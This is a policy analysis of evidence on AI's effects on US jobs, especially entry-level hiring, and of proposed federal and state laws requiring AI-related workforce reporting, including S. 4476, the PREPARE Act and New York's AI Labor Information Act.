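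Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, William Rodgers and Kassens, describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy in which employers keep their staff but recruit few new people. But according to Higher Ed Dive, they also attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds to growing demand for the skills that AI jobs require. That finding concerns the skills employers want, not whether AI is doing junior employees' work. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, also attributes graduates' difficulties to a low overall hiring rate, and its *Class of 2026* finds no large AI-induced losses in high-tech industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can partly answer that point, because the gap they found barely changes when they leave out computer occupations.

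### Studies that use records of AI use

Exposure scores can't show whether anyone in an occupation uses AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use Anthropic's data on Claude conversations. These data separate automation, where Claude does the task, from uses that help a person do it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth is about 10 percentage points lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's automation score. Uses that help a person show no such drop in growth, and for workers over 40 they are associated with slightly faster growth. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

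Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment changed and base pay mostly didn't, but another study using Claude data finds nearly the opposite. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It finds no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023.

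The employment results may be compatible. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a 19% shortfall among some of them would lower total employment by less than 2%, which could easily go unnoticed in occupation-wide figures. The wage results are harder to reconcile, though some of the disagreement might arise because ADP's base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime and tips.

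The most convincing study so far is Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026). It links GitHub's records of which companies bought Copilot, its AI coding assistant, to employment histories that the data company Revelio Labs compiles largely from LinkedIn profiles. The study covers 5,414 firms that together employ 38% of US programmers, and runs to June 2025.

Companies that buy AI early differ from those that don't, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon avoid this problem by using the dates of firms' contract reviews with GitHub. All the firms already stored their code on GitHub and met its sales staff on a schedule set before Copilot existed. Buying a new tool at one of these meetings is much easier than starting a separate purchase. A firm with a review in February 2023 was therefore likely to adopt Copilot sooner than one with a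 review in November, for reasons that had little to do with its hiring plans.

A year after their reviews, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Most of the reviewed firms did not change their adoption because of the review, so the effect on hiring must be considerably larger at the firms that did. Raymond and Dillon calculate this larger effect from quarterly figures by dividing a review's effect on hiring by its effect on adoption. They estimate that Copilot reduced technical hiring by 29% at the firms that adopted it because of a review, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39.

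They found no increase in separations and no change in total technical headcount over that first year. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones didn't fall. Reviews held before Copilot came out had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of non-technical staff such as accountants. Both results make it less likely that the fall in junior hiring was due to budget cuts that coincided with the reviews.

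A simpler method gives badly misleading results on the same data. Comparing eventual adopters with other firms before and after ChatGPT's release suggests that AI reduced technical hiring by 10% but increased technical headcount by 7%. Both results mostly reflect a hiring boom at the adopting firms in 2021. This could help explain why some earlier research cited by Meng and Chen associated Copilot with more hiring of entry-level engineers.

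The study's findings may not apply broadly. The average firm in it had more than 8,000 employees, and the engineers these firms didn't hire may have found work at smaller companies. Copilot in 2023 and 2024 was also far less capable than the coding agents of late 2026. One of the two researchers works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a finding that Copilot reduces entry-level hiring is unlikely to help Microsoft sell it. The study also attributes at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to the wider slump in those occupations.

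### The missing white-collar jobs

In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the report's explanation that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but are "not being hired in the first place".

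The missing jobs are the difference between actual white-collar employment, about 31.9 million, and the 33.4 million on the trend line, a gap of 4.5%. If underlying growth had slowed by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year since the end of 2019, that would account for the whole gap. Growth could easily have slowed for reasons other than AI, and the report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

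The pattern is not entirely an artifact of the trend line. White-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed across the broader economy.

RAISE US has no obvious interest in overstating or understating AI's effects. It aims to help workers through the disruption, but its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

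The emphasis on hiring fits the July 29 Senate testimony of Liya Palagashvili, a Mercatus Center economist. She called the figures for young workers in exposed fields "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs", Roll Call reported. The August payroll revision and the Copilot study, both released after the hearing, support her on this point. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on California unemployment claims that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

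Slower hiring can be as harmful as layoffs, but it hurts people trying to get a first job rather than those who already have one. Slower hiring is also harder to see, because nobody can identify the particular graduates a company would have hired.

### The working group on age and occupation

Section 6(e) of the bill deals with this gap in the evidence by creating a working group on age and occupation. Under the U.S. Senate text, the group would develop a way "to publish or enhance" public data that combine age and occupation. In his March letter to the statistical agencies, Warner had already noted growing attention to AI's effect on "new labor entrants" (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

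This modest clause is more relevant to the dispute over entry-level jobs than anything the companies would submit. The dispute is about whether employment of young people in particular occupations is weakening, when that began and how large the effect is nationally. Answering those questions requires employment figures by age, occupation and date. The clause would apply even if no AI company sent the department data.

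Some tables of this kind exist, but each has a serious weakness. The Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, asks for both age and occupation, and BLS publishes an annual table that combines them. The trouble is the number of people in each cell. Suppose an occupation employs 200,000 people aged 22 to 25, and each person in the survey represents about 2,500 workers. The estimate would then rest on 80 people, with a margin of error of roughly

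1.96 × √80 / 80 ≈ 22%

The margin of error on a change between two separate samples of that size would be about 31%, so a real decline of 19% could disappear or look twice as large. Combining months helps less than surveying new households would, because the survey returns to the same households.

Estimates of employment changes in AI-exposed occupations can depend on how the data are weighted. In Meng and Chen's main comparison using the Current Population Survey, young workers' relative employment in exposed occupations fell by about 12%. When they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the estimated decline shrank to 2% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

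The American Community Survey is much larger but slower, so the August 2026 payroll paper could use its data only through 2024. The government records in Tucker's study avoid sampling error by covering nearly all private employers, but they classify people by industry instead of occupation. A hospital's billing clerks and nurses are counted in the same industry, although AI may affect their work very differently.

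The working group could start by pooling several years of survey data and publishing the margins of error. A more ambitious option would be to add occupations to the wage records employers already file, which Palagashvili recommended so that people could see "which specific jobs are growing or shrinking". That would come close to the ideal data Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe, which are frequent records of all employment with ages and occupations. It would also mean more paperwork for employers, and section 6(e) doesn't give the group power to require the change.

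The group should also look for a way to publish hires and separations, because employment tables alone would not distinguish the call center with layoffs from the one with slower hiring. Both ended up with 800 agents. The phrase "labor-market data" is broad enough to include hires and separations. Hiring rates can mislead too. Tucker found that young workers' hiring rate in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because those industries had fewer young workers, which raised the rate. A firm that once hired 20 people a year for a staff of 100 has the same 20% hiring rate if it now hires 16 for a staff of 80.

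Better tables could show whether the national gap is closer to ADP's estimate or to the much smaller one in the Census survey. They would have no data on which employers use AI, so they could not show how much of the gap AI caused.

### Tasks, occupations and what a usage database could add

According to the bill's findings, AI is so far changing tasks rather than eliminating whole occupations. The claim about occupations is well supported. None of these studies shows an occupation disappearing, and employment in the most exposed group in the payroll data is still growing.

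There is also good evidence that AI changes tasks. In a survey of more than 26,000 European workers who use computers, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that AI users were about 13 percentage points more likely than comparable non-users to say that technology had displaced some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, made a similar point to the Stanford Social Innovation Review: "AI doesn't automate away jobs. It automates tasks." He added that the effect on jobs depends partly on what employers do with the savings.

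But the finding leaves out hiring, where the best evidence of an effect on employment now lies. In the Copilot study, AI took over some coding, and within a year companies were recruiting fewer junior engineers for the jobs that involved the most coding. Such jobs had accounted for 72% of junior technical hires, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cut this to 52%. So AI had already affected employment by changing tasks, even though the occupation of software engineer survived. The finding is literally true, but it could lead lawmakers to underestimate AI's effect on employment.

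A usage database could still help. Sharfuddin (2026), another Mercatus economist, told a House subcommittee that the federal government needs to measure AI use at work better before anyone can evaluate its effects. Current research relies heavily on usage data from Claude, whose users do an unusual amount of coding. Data from several companies would give a more balanced view of which tasks people use AI for.

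Figures on AI use would be most useful for testing claims about particular places and dates. If AI were reducing translation jobs, employment should fall more where people started using it for translation sooner. If the jobs disappeared before people started using it, AI would be an unlikely cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have tried a version of this test with Anthropic's state figures. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and by the smallest amount in the states that use it least. This is suggestive, but high-use states differ from the others in many other ways.

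Broad categories such as "writing" would limit this kind of work, though researchers could compare "coding" with programmers' employment. The bill also doesn't call for companies to separate automation from assistance, and the payroll study's most informative result depends on that distinction.

The two-year look-back is also too short to show whether AI use rose before or after hiring of young workers in exposed jobs fell. A company that first reported in October 2027 could go back only to October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT came out, so the database would miss the period when those workers began to fall behind.

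BLS could do more than the public with submissions from enterprise customers because it would know which employer sent each one and already collects that employer's headcount. If its confidentiality rules allowed it, BLS could link submissions to headcounts and publish combined results for many employers. But employers that choose to use AI and report on it may have been hiring differently all along, a problem that Raymond and Dillon needed GitHub's contract dates to overcome.

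## Bills and state laws that would make employers report

The main alternative to S. 4476 is to require employers to report how AI has affected their workforce. That would produce the outcome data that the bill leaves out, but the figures would depend on employers' own judgments about why they hired people or let them go.

### The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

The most direct version of this idea is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, S. 3108, which Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in November 2025. It would cover publicly traded companies and federal agencies, and the Labor Department could extend it to some private companies by regulation. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, an employer would have to report how many people it had laid off because of AI, how many it had hired because of AI, how many positions it had left unfilled, and how many workers it was retraining.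 The department would compile the answers into a public report. Three House members introduced a version of the bill in June 2026 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

The count of unfilled positions may matter most, because the best evidence so far suggests that AI reduces hiring more than it increases layoffs. The call center that shrank from 1,000 agents to 800 by not replacing people who quit would report no layoffs and 200 unfilled positions. This count is also the hardest to get right, because a company keeps a list of the people it dismissed but probably not of the jobs it would have advertised if AI didn't exist. Raymond and Dillon needed records from thousands of firms to estimate that number for programmers, and a personnel office would have only its own company's records.

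The bill's supporters disagree about how much is already known. Hawley says that AI is already replacing American workers, and cites projections that it could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the House version, says that nobody yet knows when, how or to what extent AI will transform the workforce. Jacobs makes the better case for a reporting law, because there would be less need for the data if the projections Hawley cites were reliable.

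### The AI Workforce PREPARE Act

S. 3339, which Jim Banks introduced in December 2025 with John Hickenlooper among its cosponsors, is partly voluntary and partly compulsory. *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Census Bureau and BLS a year to add or improve AI questions in five existing surveys. The questions would cover which types of AI people use and how often, which occupations or tasks AI affects most, and whether it changes the time people spend on their work or the quality of that work. The surveys would avoid the worst problem with the Warner–Budd database, which is that it depends on which AI companies volunteer, but the bill authorizes no extra money for the questions.

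Section 202 would create a voluntary data-sharing program much like the one in S. 4476, but it is better drafted in several ways. It expressly applies CIPSEA, the confidentiality law for federal statistics, and forbids using companies' data in regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. Its exemption from public records requests cites the paragraph of FOIA that S. 4476 omits. Each company's submission would have to include an assessment of the data's limitations, including known gaps in coverage, and the Labor Department would have to develop ways to reduce selection bias. A bank that runs an AI model only for its own staff could clearly take part. The section authorizes $7 million through fiscal year 2030.

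It offers companies a small reward for taking part, which is a place on a public list. The department would normally publish statistics at least every six months, and the bill suggests including figures on AI use by occupation, which S. 4476 doesn't list. But the Warner–Budd bill specifies the data in more detail and includes a two-year look-back that section 202 lacks.

The compulsory part of the PREPARE Act would add to the notices required by the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Under that law, employers with at least 100 full-time workers must generally give 60 days' notice before a mass layoff or plant closing. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have to say so in the notice, describe the AI and how it was used, and estimate the percentage of the job losses attributable to it. The employer would also have to list anything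 it had done to retrain people before the layoff.

This rule would not cover many AI-related job losses. A layoff at one site normally counts as a mass layoff only if it affects at least 50 people and at least a third of the workers there, or at least 500 people regardless of their share. A call center that dismissed 200 of its 1,000 agents would meet neither threshold.

The rule also has a gap that its drafters may not have intended. The PREPARE Act would require the AI statement only for mass layoffs, which the WARN Act defines separately from plant closings. If a company shut the whole call center and gave the work to a chatbot, it would have to announce the closing but would not have to mention AI.

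Even where the rule applied, someone would have to gather the employers' statements. Employers send WARN notices to workers or their unions and to state and local officials, not to the Labor Department. Section 204, which contains the new rule, doesn't require the department to collect the statements or publish a total.

The bill would also require forecasts for at least 15 occupations that AI might affect. Each forecast would normally give a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile for employment two, four and eight years ahead, and the department would later score it against what happened. If the forecasters judge their uncertainty well, about 60% of outcomes should fall inside the ranges. Scoring the forecasts is sensible because people often make predictions about AI but seldom check them.

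At the Senate subcommittee hearing on July 29, 2026, Banks complained that existing statistics too often fail to show how AI is changing the tasks in each occupation or causing workers to move between jobs. Roll Call reported that Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, supported the bill and asked for standard definitions so that "we compare apples to apples". Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes hiring by skill, worried that companies would automate the demanding parts of jobs that prepare employees to become supervisors. None of the counts in these bills would show this, because the jobs would still exist.

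Liya Palagashvili suggested linking businesses' survey answers about AI to data on their hiring and wages. An employer would then only have to report whether it used AI, and researchers could compare its hiring with that of similar employers that didn't. Early adopters would still differ from other companies, but the comparison wouldn't rely on an executive's explanation of a layoff.

### New York's AI Labor Information Act

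New York's legislature finished passing a broader reporting bill on June 4, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). The text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), covers any business operating in the state that has more than 50 employees or is publicly traded. By March 1 each year, the business would have to give the state labor department three estimates for the previous calendar year:

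- employees who lost their jobs or had their hours cut because of AI
- employees it hired, or whose hours it increased, because of AI
- previously filled positions that it decided not to fill because of AI

AI need only be part of the reason in each case. The business would also have to describe its objectives for using AI, how often and for how long it does so, any human oversight, and how it protects sensitive personal data. The New York bill is therefore unusual in collecting both usage and outcome data from the same employer.

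In the three estimates, someone who loses two hours a week counts the same as someone who loses a job, unless the state's reporting form separates them. A company that canceled a plan to create 50 junior positions wouldn't have to report them, because nobody had filled them. The text also doesn't specify whether a national company should count all its employees or only those in New York, which could greatly change the totals.

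The state would publish aggregate results by sector, region and business size within 120 days of the deadline. A layoff in January 2027 would go into a company's March 2028 report and might not appear in the published figures until late June 2028, almost 18 months after it happened.

A business that failed to report could face a fine of up to $500 a day. If it fixed the problem within 90 days of receiving notice of the violation, the state would have to waive or reduce the fine. The bill has no separate penalty for a careless or implausibly low estimate.

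Unions are among the New York bill's main backers, though none appear on the Warner–Budd bill's list of supporters. In August the AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters joined the state bill's sponsors in urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The main sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, argued that the state needs recurring data to protect workers before it is too late.

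The Business Council of New York State sets out employers' opposition in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*. The council objects that the state labor department could add reporting requirements at any time, which the bill does allow. It also fears that the reports would expose trade secrets. The state would publish only aggregate data, but the bill has no clause keeping individual companies' reports confidential. New York's public records law has a general exemption for trade secrets, so the risk is probably modest, though a short confidentiality clause would have been easy to add.

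As of early December 2026, there was no report that Hochul had signed or vetoed the bill. She has until the end of the year, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). If she signs it unchanged, the first reports will be due on March 1, 2027, and will cover 2026, when employers had no duty to track the information they would have to report.

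Her recent decisions offer few clues. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that on November 23 she finished acting on a batch of 61 bills, signing 40 and vetoing 21. She agreed with lawmakers on changes to at least five of them, to be passed next year, and she could make a similar deal here to postpone the first reports. One of the vetoed bills would have required generative AI systems to warn users about inaccurate answers. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Hochul thought it might violate free-speech protections and called it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". The free-speech concern seems less relevant to a report that an employer files with the state, but businesses could easily make the one-size-fits-all complaint about a law that treats a 51-person firm and a global bank alike.

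### What layoff notices have revealed so far

In 2025, New York's labor department changed the state's WARN process so that businesses must disclose whether layoffs are related to AI. Giella reported that no WARN notice had cited AI as of December 3, 2026.

Employers have been much more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job-cut announcements, found that US employers had cited AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026 through November, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Those cuts made up 21% of all the cuts it counted in 2026. New York has roughly 6% of US jobs, so its proportional share would be about 8,500. Some of those cuts would have been too small or too spread out to require a notice, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

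Giella says the zero could mean that AI isn't driving layoffs or that employers aren't reporting the reason accurately. AI may also mostly slow hiring, which layoff notices don't record. But employers elsewhere blame AI for a fifth of their cuts, so the zero probably has more to do with reluctance to admit it on a state form. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Newsweek that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

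California's stricter version, Senate Bill 951, takes effect in July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30. Employers will have to add information about AI to the notices they already give before mass layoffs, relocations and closures. They must do so when AI or other automated technology "wholly or substantially" causes displacement by replacing or automating jobs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The state will publish a quarterly summary and study AI's effects on hiring. Thresholds and penalties stay the same, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. California's threshold, generally 50 layoffs at a site within 30 days, is lower than the federal one, so the state could learn about the call center that dismissed 200 of its 1,000 agents. Connecticut has also asked about AI and other technological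 change in layoff notices since October 2026.

### One layoff with three causes

All of these schemes require an employer to decide which job losses are due to AI, and there is often no single right answer. Suppose an insurer has 640 claims handlers at one site but only enough work for 600, because it overhired during the pandemic. Each handler settles 100 claims a month. The insurer then loses a large client, which cuts its monthly claims from 60,000 to 45,000, and installs an AI system that lets each handler settle 125. It now needs only 360 handlers, so it lays off 280.

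Forty of those jobs were already surplus. The other 240 disappeared because of the lost client and the AI system, but AI's share depends on which change the insurer considers first:

| Order of calculation | Jobs lost to the smaller workload | Jobs lost to AI | AI's share of all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost client, then AI | 150 | 90 | 32% |
| AI, then lost client | 120 | 120 | 43% |

If the client leaves first, the remaining 45,000 claims require 450 people at the old speed, and AI then reduces that to 360, a cut of 90 jobs. If AI comes first, it reduces the staff needed for 60,000 claims from 600 to 480, a cut of 120 jobs, and losing the client then reduces it to 360. Both calculations are correct, but the number of jobs lost to AI differs by 30 because either change would have eliminated those 30 on its own.

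The layoff is large enough to require a federal WARN notice, so under the PREPARE Act the insurer would have to decide whether AI was a substantial factor. The bill doesn't define the term, but it gives the Secretary of Labor 300 days to issue guidance. If "substantial" meant more than half, the notice wouldn't have to mention AI under either calculation, although at least 90 people lost their jobs because of the system. If it meant 40%, whether the notice had to mention AI would depend on the order of the calculation. If it meant anything more than trivial, the insurer would have to disclose AI's role, but it could in good faith estimate the share at either 32% or 43%.

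The department could reduce this ambiguity with guidance, for example by telling employers to compare their actual layoffs with the layoffs they would have made without AI. The insurer would then report 90 jobs, or 32%, and another employer with the same facts would report the same figure. But the guidance wouldn't establish what would have happened without AI. The insurer may have bought the AI system only because losing the client forced it to cut costs, in which case it might be fairer to attribute all 240 losses to the client's departure.

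Under the state tests, the same layoff could count as 280 AI-related job losses in New York and none in California. New York's bill covers employees displaced "due in full or in part" to AI. The insurer could report 90, 120 or even all 280, because AI contributed to the layoff and nobody can say which handlers it displaced. In California, the insurer might argue that it has nothing to disclose because the system made handlers faster and didn't replace or automate anyone's job.

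David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, makes much the same criticism of the New York bill. He told the National Law Review that employers' answers would be inconsistent because most AI tools make workers more productive and don't directly replace them. The Business Council goes further and calls accurate tracking "operationally impossible". That seems overstated, because employers could follow a clear rule if the state gave them one. But the council is right that the current wording would leave employers guessing a lot.

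GovAI's review raises the same doubt about attribution. It covers six federal bills introduced up to March 15, 2026, including the Clarity Act and the PREPARE Act, but not S. 4476, which came out about six weeks later and doesn't require anyone to give a cause for a layoff. GovAI warns that Congress could waste resources by overreacting to fears of job loss, or leave workers without support by preparing too little. Bad attribution data could push lawmakers toward either mistake.

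### Why employers might exaggerate or hide AI's role

Even an employer that knew the right answer might not give it. A chief executive who has lost a client and hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders in a letter that AI was the reason for cutting the company from about 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. Oracle told investors that AI had led to reductions in its workforce, in a year when its headcount fell by about 21,000, but it didn't say how much of the fall was due to AI. These statements may be true, but outsiders can't tell whether they are, and investors tend to like hearing them.

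Admitting in a notice to the state that AI led to job losses could bring bad publicity, trouble with unions, new regulation or even a tax. Hinchey's 2025 bill would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. She told the National Law Review that she dropped the tax because it wasn't clear enough where the money would go. A company might reasonably worry that the numbers it reports today will be used to tax it in a few years.

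Estimates of AI's role in layoffs vary widely. By July 1, 2026, SkillSyncer had recorded 267 layoff events, 56% of which cited AI or automation as a contributing cause. Challenger's figure through November was 21% of job cuts. In a Gallup poll published in June, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the primary reason. The figure on New York's notices is zero. Some of the variation comes from definitions, because AI can be a contributing cause without being the primary one, and a count of events treats a layoff of ten people the same as a layoff of ten thousand. But workers may also not know why they lost their jobs, and employers have reasons to tell different audiences different things.

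A mandatory reporting law with audits and penalties for false figures would help prevent deliberate lies. It would do less to prevent self-serving estimates, because an employer that wanted a low number could choose the calculation that gives 32% over the one that gives 43% without lying. The PREPARE Act's good-faith rule would protect that choice.

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, suggests that New York work with AI labs to get timelier data on AI use instead of relying mainly on employers' reports. His proposal, which is close to the Warner–Budd approach, would avoid the attribution problem but leave out the job losses that New York wants to know about.

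### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Obligation and sanction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4476 | AI providers and enterprise customers | Mix of AI tasks by place, age and date | Voluntary; injunction for knowingly false data | Online database and annual summary |
| Clarity Act | Public companies, federal agencies and possibly others | AI-related layoffs, hires, unfilled positions and retraining | Mandatory, every quarter | Public report |
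| PREPARE Act, data sharing | AI developers, deployers and other private entities | AI adoption and use | Voluntary | Normally every six months |
| PREPARE Act, layoff notices | Employers planning a mass layoff | Whether AI was a substantial factor, and its estimated share | Mandatory; a good-faith estimate is enough | No requirement in section 204 |
| New York bill | Businesses with more than 50 employees, and all public companies | AI-related changes in jobs and hours, unfilled positions and AI use | Mandatory, every year; up to $500 a day for not reporting | Annual report |
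| California law | Employers giving notice of mass layoffs, relocations or closures | AI's role, if it wholly or substantially caused displacement | Mandatory; existing WARN penalties | Quarterly summary |

Only the Clarity Act and the New York bill would count positions left unfilled because of AI, so they come closest to measuring its effect on hiring, but they would also rely most heavily on guesses. The table leaves out the PREPARE Act's survey questions because they would go to samples of households and businesses. Those questions may well produce the most trustworthy data, since people answering a confidential survey have less to gain by exaggerating or hiding their use of AI.

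### What would happen to state laws

A company with offices in several states could soon face different definitions of an AI-related job loss. The findings in S. 4476 refer to reducing "fragmentation across States", but the bill has no clause overriding state law.

Federal law can still displace state law without such a clause, for instance when a company can't obey both or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Neither seems likely here. A company could send BLS nothing and still file its annual report in New York. The federal program is about AI use, while the state laws are mainly about what happens to workers, so compulsory state reports probably wouldn't undermine Congress's choice of a voluntary program. An AI provider would have a somewhat stronger case for obstruction if a state forced it to hand over the same usage statistics it could withhold from BLS.

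The Business Council told New York lawmakers that federal law would probably soon supersede their bill. Congress might pass such a law, but S. 4476 isn't written to supersede state laws. It could make state rules more uniform only if states chose to wait for the federal data or adopt the federal task categories, and a state that wants to count layoffs would have little reason to do either. The PREPARE Act's guidance on "substantial factor" might do more, because states could copy the definition into their own layoff notices.

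## What the government already collects, and its agreements with AI companies

Even without S. 4476, the federal government collects a great deal of data on employment and a growing amount on AI use. But it rarely connects the two. No federal source records a worker's occupation and employer together with whether that employer uses AI.

### Surveys of workers and employers

The Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey, covers about 60,000 households, too few for reliable figures on young workers in many occupations. Its response rate has also declined over the past decade, according to *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026), a brief by Mary Beech for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank. Beech worked on technology policy at the Labor Department under President Biden.

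The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) counts openings, hires and separations each month. These figures would distinguish a call center that lays people off from one that stops replacing those who quit. But JOLTS has no detail on occupations, so a fall in hiring at banks could mean fewer tellers, fewer programmers or both. BLS is also switching from monthly to annual releases of the state figures, Newsroom America reported in September 2026.

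The most complete records come from unemployment insurance. Nearly all employers report each worker's earnings to a state agency every quarter, and the states pass the records to the Census Bureau. The bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics program links workers to employers and can follow them from job to job. The data arrive four to six months late and omit independent contractors. They also omit occupation, so if a company hired 50 fewer junior programmers and 50 more salespeople of the same age, its hiring would look unchanged.

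The fourth source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which includes a question about AI.

| Source | Occupation | Hires and separations | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | Yes | Not counted directly | No |
| JOLTS | No | Yes | No |
| Linked wage records | No | Yes | No |
| BTOS | No | Only whether staff numbers rose or fell | Yes |

Researchers often try to fill the gap with O*NET, but Beech notes that each occupation's profile is based on an average of 71 observations and that some of the data date from 2006. A study that matches this year's AI conversations to O*NET may therefore be using job descriptions from before workers used chatbots.

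### How many businesses use AI

The Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, drawn from a sample of 1.2 million, according to its page *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) Data*. In the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% in early November 2025. Both figures appear in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census results by the consulting firm Kent Applied.

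The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) questionnaire asks, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?" Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the old wording was not meant to capture simple tasks like drafting emails.

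In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that measured adoption rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, then jumped to about 18% when the survey question changed. Someone who joined the two series would conclude that AI use had nearly doubled within weeks. The Labor Department could easily create the same problem in the Warner–Budd database if it changed its task categories after a year or two.

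Other measures of adoption are much higher. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is higher because larger firms are more likely to use AI. For example, if nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 110, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but the weighted figure is 55%. The weighted figure doesn't show how many of the 110 employees use AI themselves.

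Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them may use a free chatbot without the knowledge of whoever fills out their company's survey. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports, using private payments data, that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The businesses in such data may be unusually willing to buy software.

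These numbers can all be right, because they measure different things. The Census figure is the best for tracking answers to a consistent question across the whole economy, but it counts a bakery that used AI once to write a menu the same as a law firm that uses it all day.

### What businesses say about AI and jobs

BTOS has also included a longer set of AI questions twice. In the latest version, businesses report whether AI performed a task that an employee used to do, helped an employee with a task, or introduced a new task. S. 4476 doesn't call for companies to make this distinction.

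The same questionnaire asks how AI affected the business's total employment over the previous six months. In the survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% answered that AI had increased employment, 2.0% that it had decreased employment, and 95.7% that it had made no difference. The answers two years earlier were almost the same. The economist Tabarrok describes these results as "So Far, So Good".

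These figures are somewhat reassuring, and they are hard to reconcile with claims that AI is already causing mass layoffs across the economy. But they are percentages of businesses, and employment could fall even if more businesses add jobs than cut them. If, because of AI, 23 out of 1,000 businesses each added two jobs and 20 each cut 50, employment would fall by 954. Tabarrok reports that answers were similar across firm sizes, which makes such an extreme case less likely, but the survey doesn't collect the number of jobs each business added or cut.

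The question could also miss slower hiring. An employer that would have added ten people without AI, but added none, may well answer that employment "did not change". The Census Bureau has proposed a partial remedy. It wants to move questions on generative AI and AI's effect on total employees into the regular survey, and to add a question on AI's effect on new employees, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The September notice opened another 30 days of public comment, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has to approve the change.

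Linking the survey to the wage records would be a better remedy. The Census Bureau holds both, but Beech found that it has not connected firms' answers about AI to their workers' jobs and pay. The survey already checks some employers' tax identification numbers, which should help with matching. Liya Palagashvili recommended this kind of link to the Senate in July. It would not require new reports from employers or data from AI companies.

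### Attempts to improve the surveys

Congress already "encourages BLS to evaluate the impact of artificial intelligence on the economy", including jobs lost and created, in a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations law. The statement doesn't require BLS to do this, and it is hard to tell what it has achieved. In August 2026 BLS published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* as part of its employment projections, but it had begun to consider AI in those projections before the senators wrote to it in March. The categories can help researchers decide where to look for job losses, but they don't measure how many jobs have been lost.

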